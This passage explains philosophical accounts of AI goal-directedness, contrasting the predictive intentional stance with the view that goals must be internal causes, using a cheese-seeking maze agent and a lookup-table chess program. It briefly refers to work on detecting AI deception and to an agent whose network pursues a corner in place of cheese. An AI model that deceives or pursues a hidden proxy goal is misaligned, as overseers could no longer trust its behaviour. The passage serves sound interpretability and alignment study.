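Some researchers think that if ascribing a goal to a system works, we needn't also ask whether the system really has that goal. Smith and colleagues follow Dennett in holding that a system has a belief or other mental state to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. In their example, a programmer says that a model is confused because it "thinks" she is using a different tool. She corrects the prompt, and the model's answers improve. Her explanation helped her fix the problem, whatever is going on inside the model.

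Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a measure in 2024. As Rajcic and Søgaard explain, a system counts as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it is trying to bring that outcome about. A mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score for pursuing cheese, and one that always makes the single best move towards it gets the highest.

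On this view, too, a mechanism can count against a goal, but only if it changes what we should predict. If we learn that part of a network responds to the top right corner, we should expect the agent to pass by some cheese, so "it wants cheese" becomes a worse guide to its behaviour. People who think that goals must be real internal causes would draw the same conclusion.

The two views disagree when a mechanism changes no predictions. Smith and colleagues, in discussing how to detect deception, describe a program that looks up all its responses in an enormous table. Suppose the table contained a strong chess player's reply to every position. We could predict the program's moves very well by assuming that it was trying to win. The program therefore has that goal if predictive success is enough, but not if a goal has to be one of the causes of each move, because the program never compares one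 move with another. The person who filled in the table did want to win, but the program only carries out her choices.
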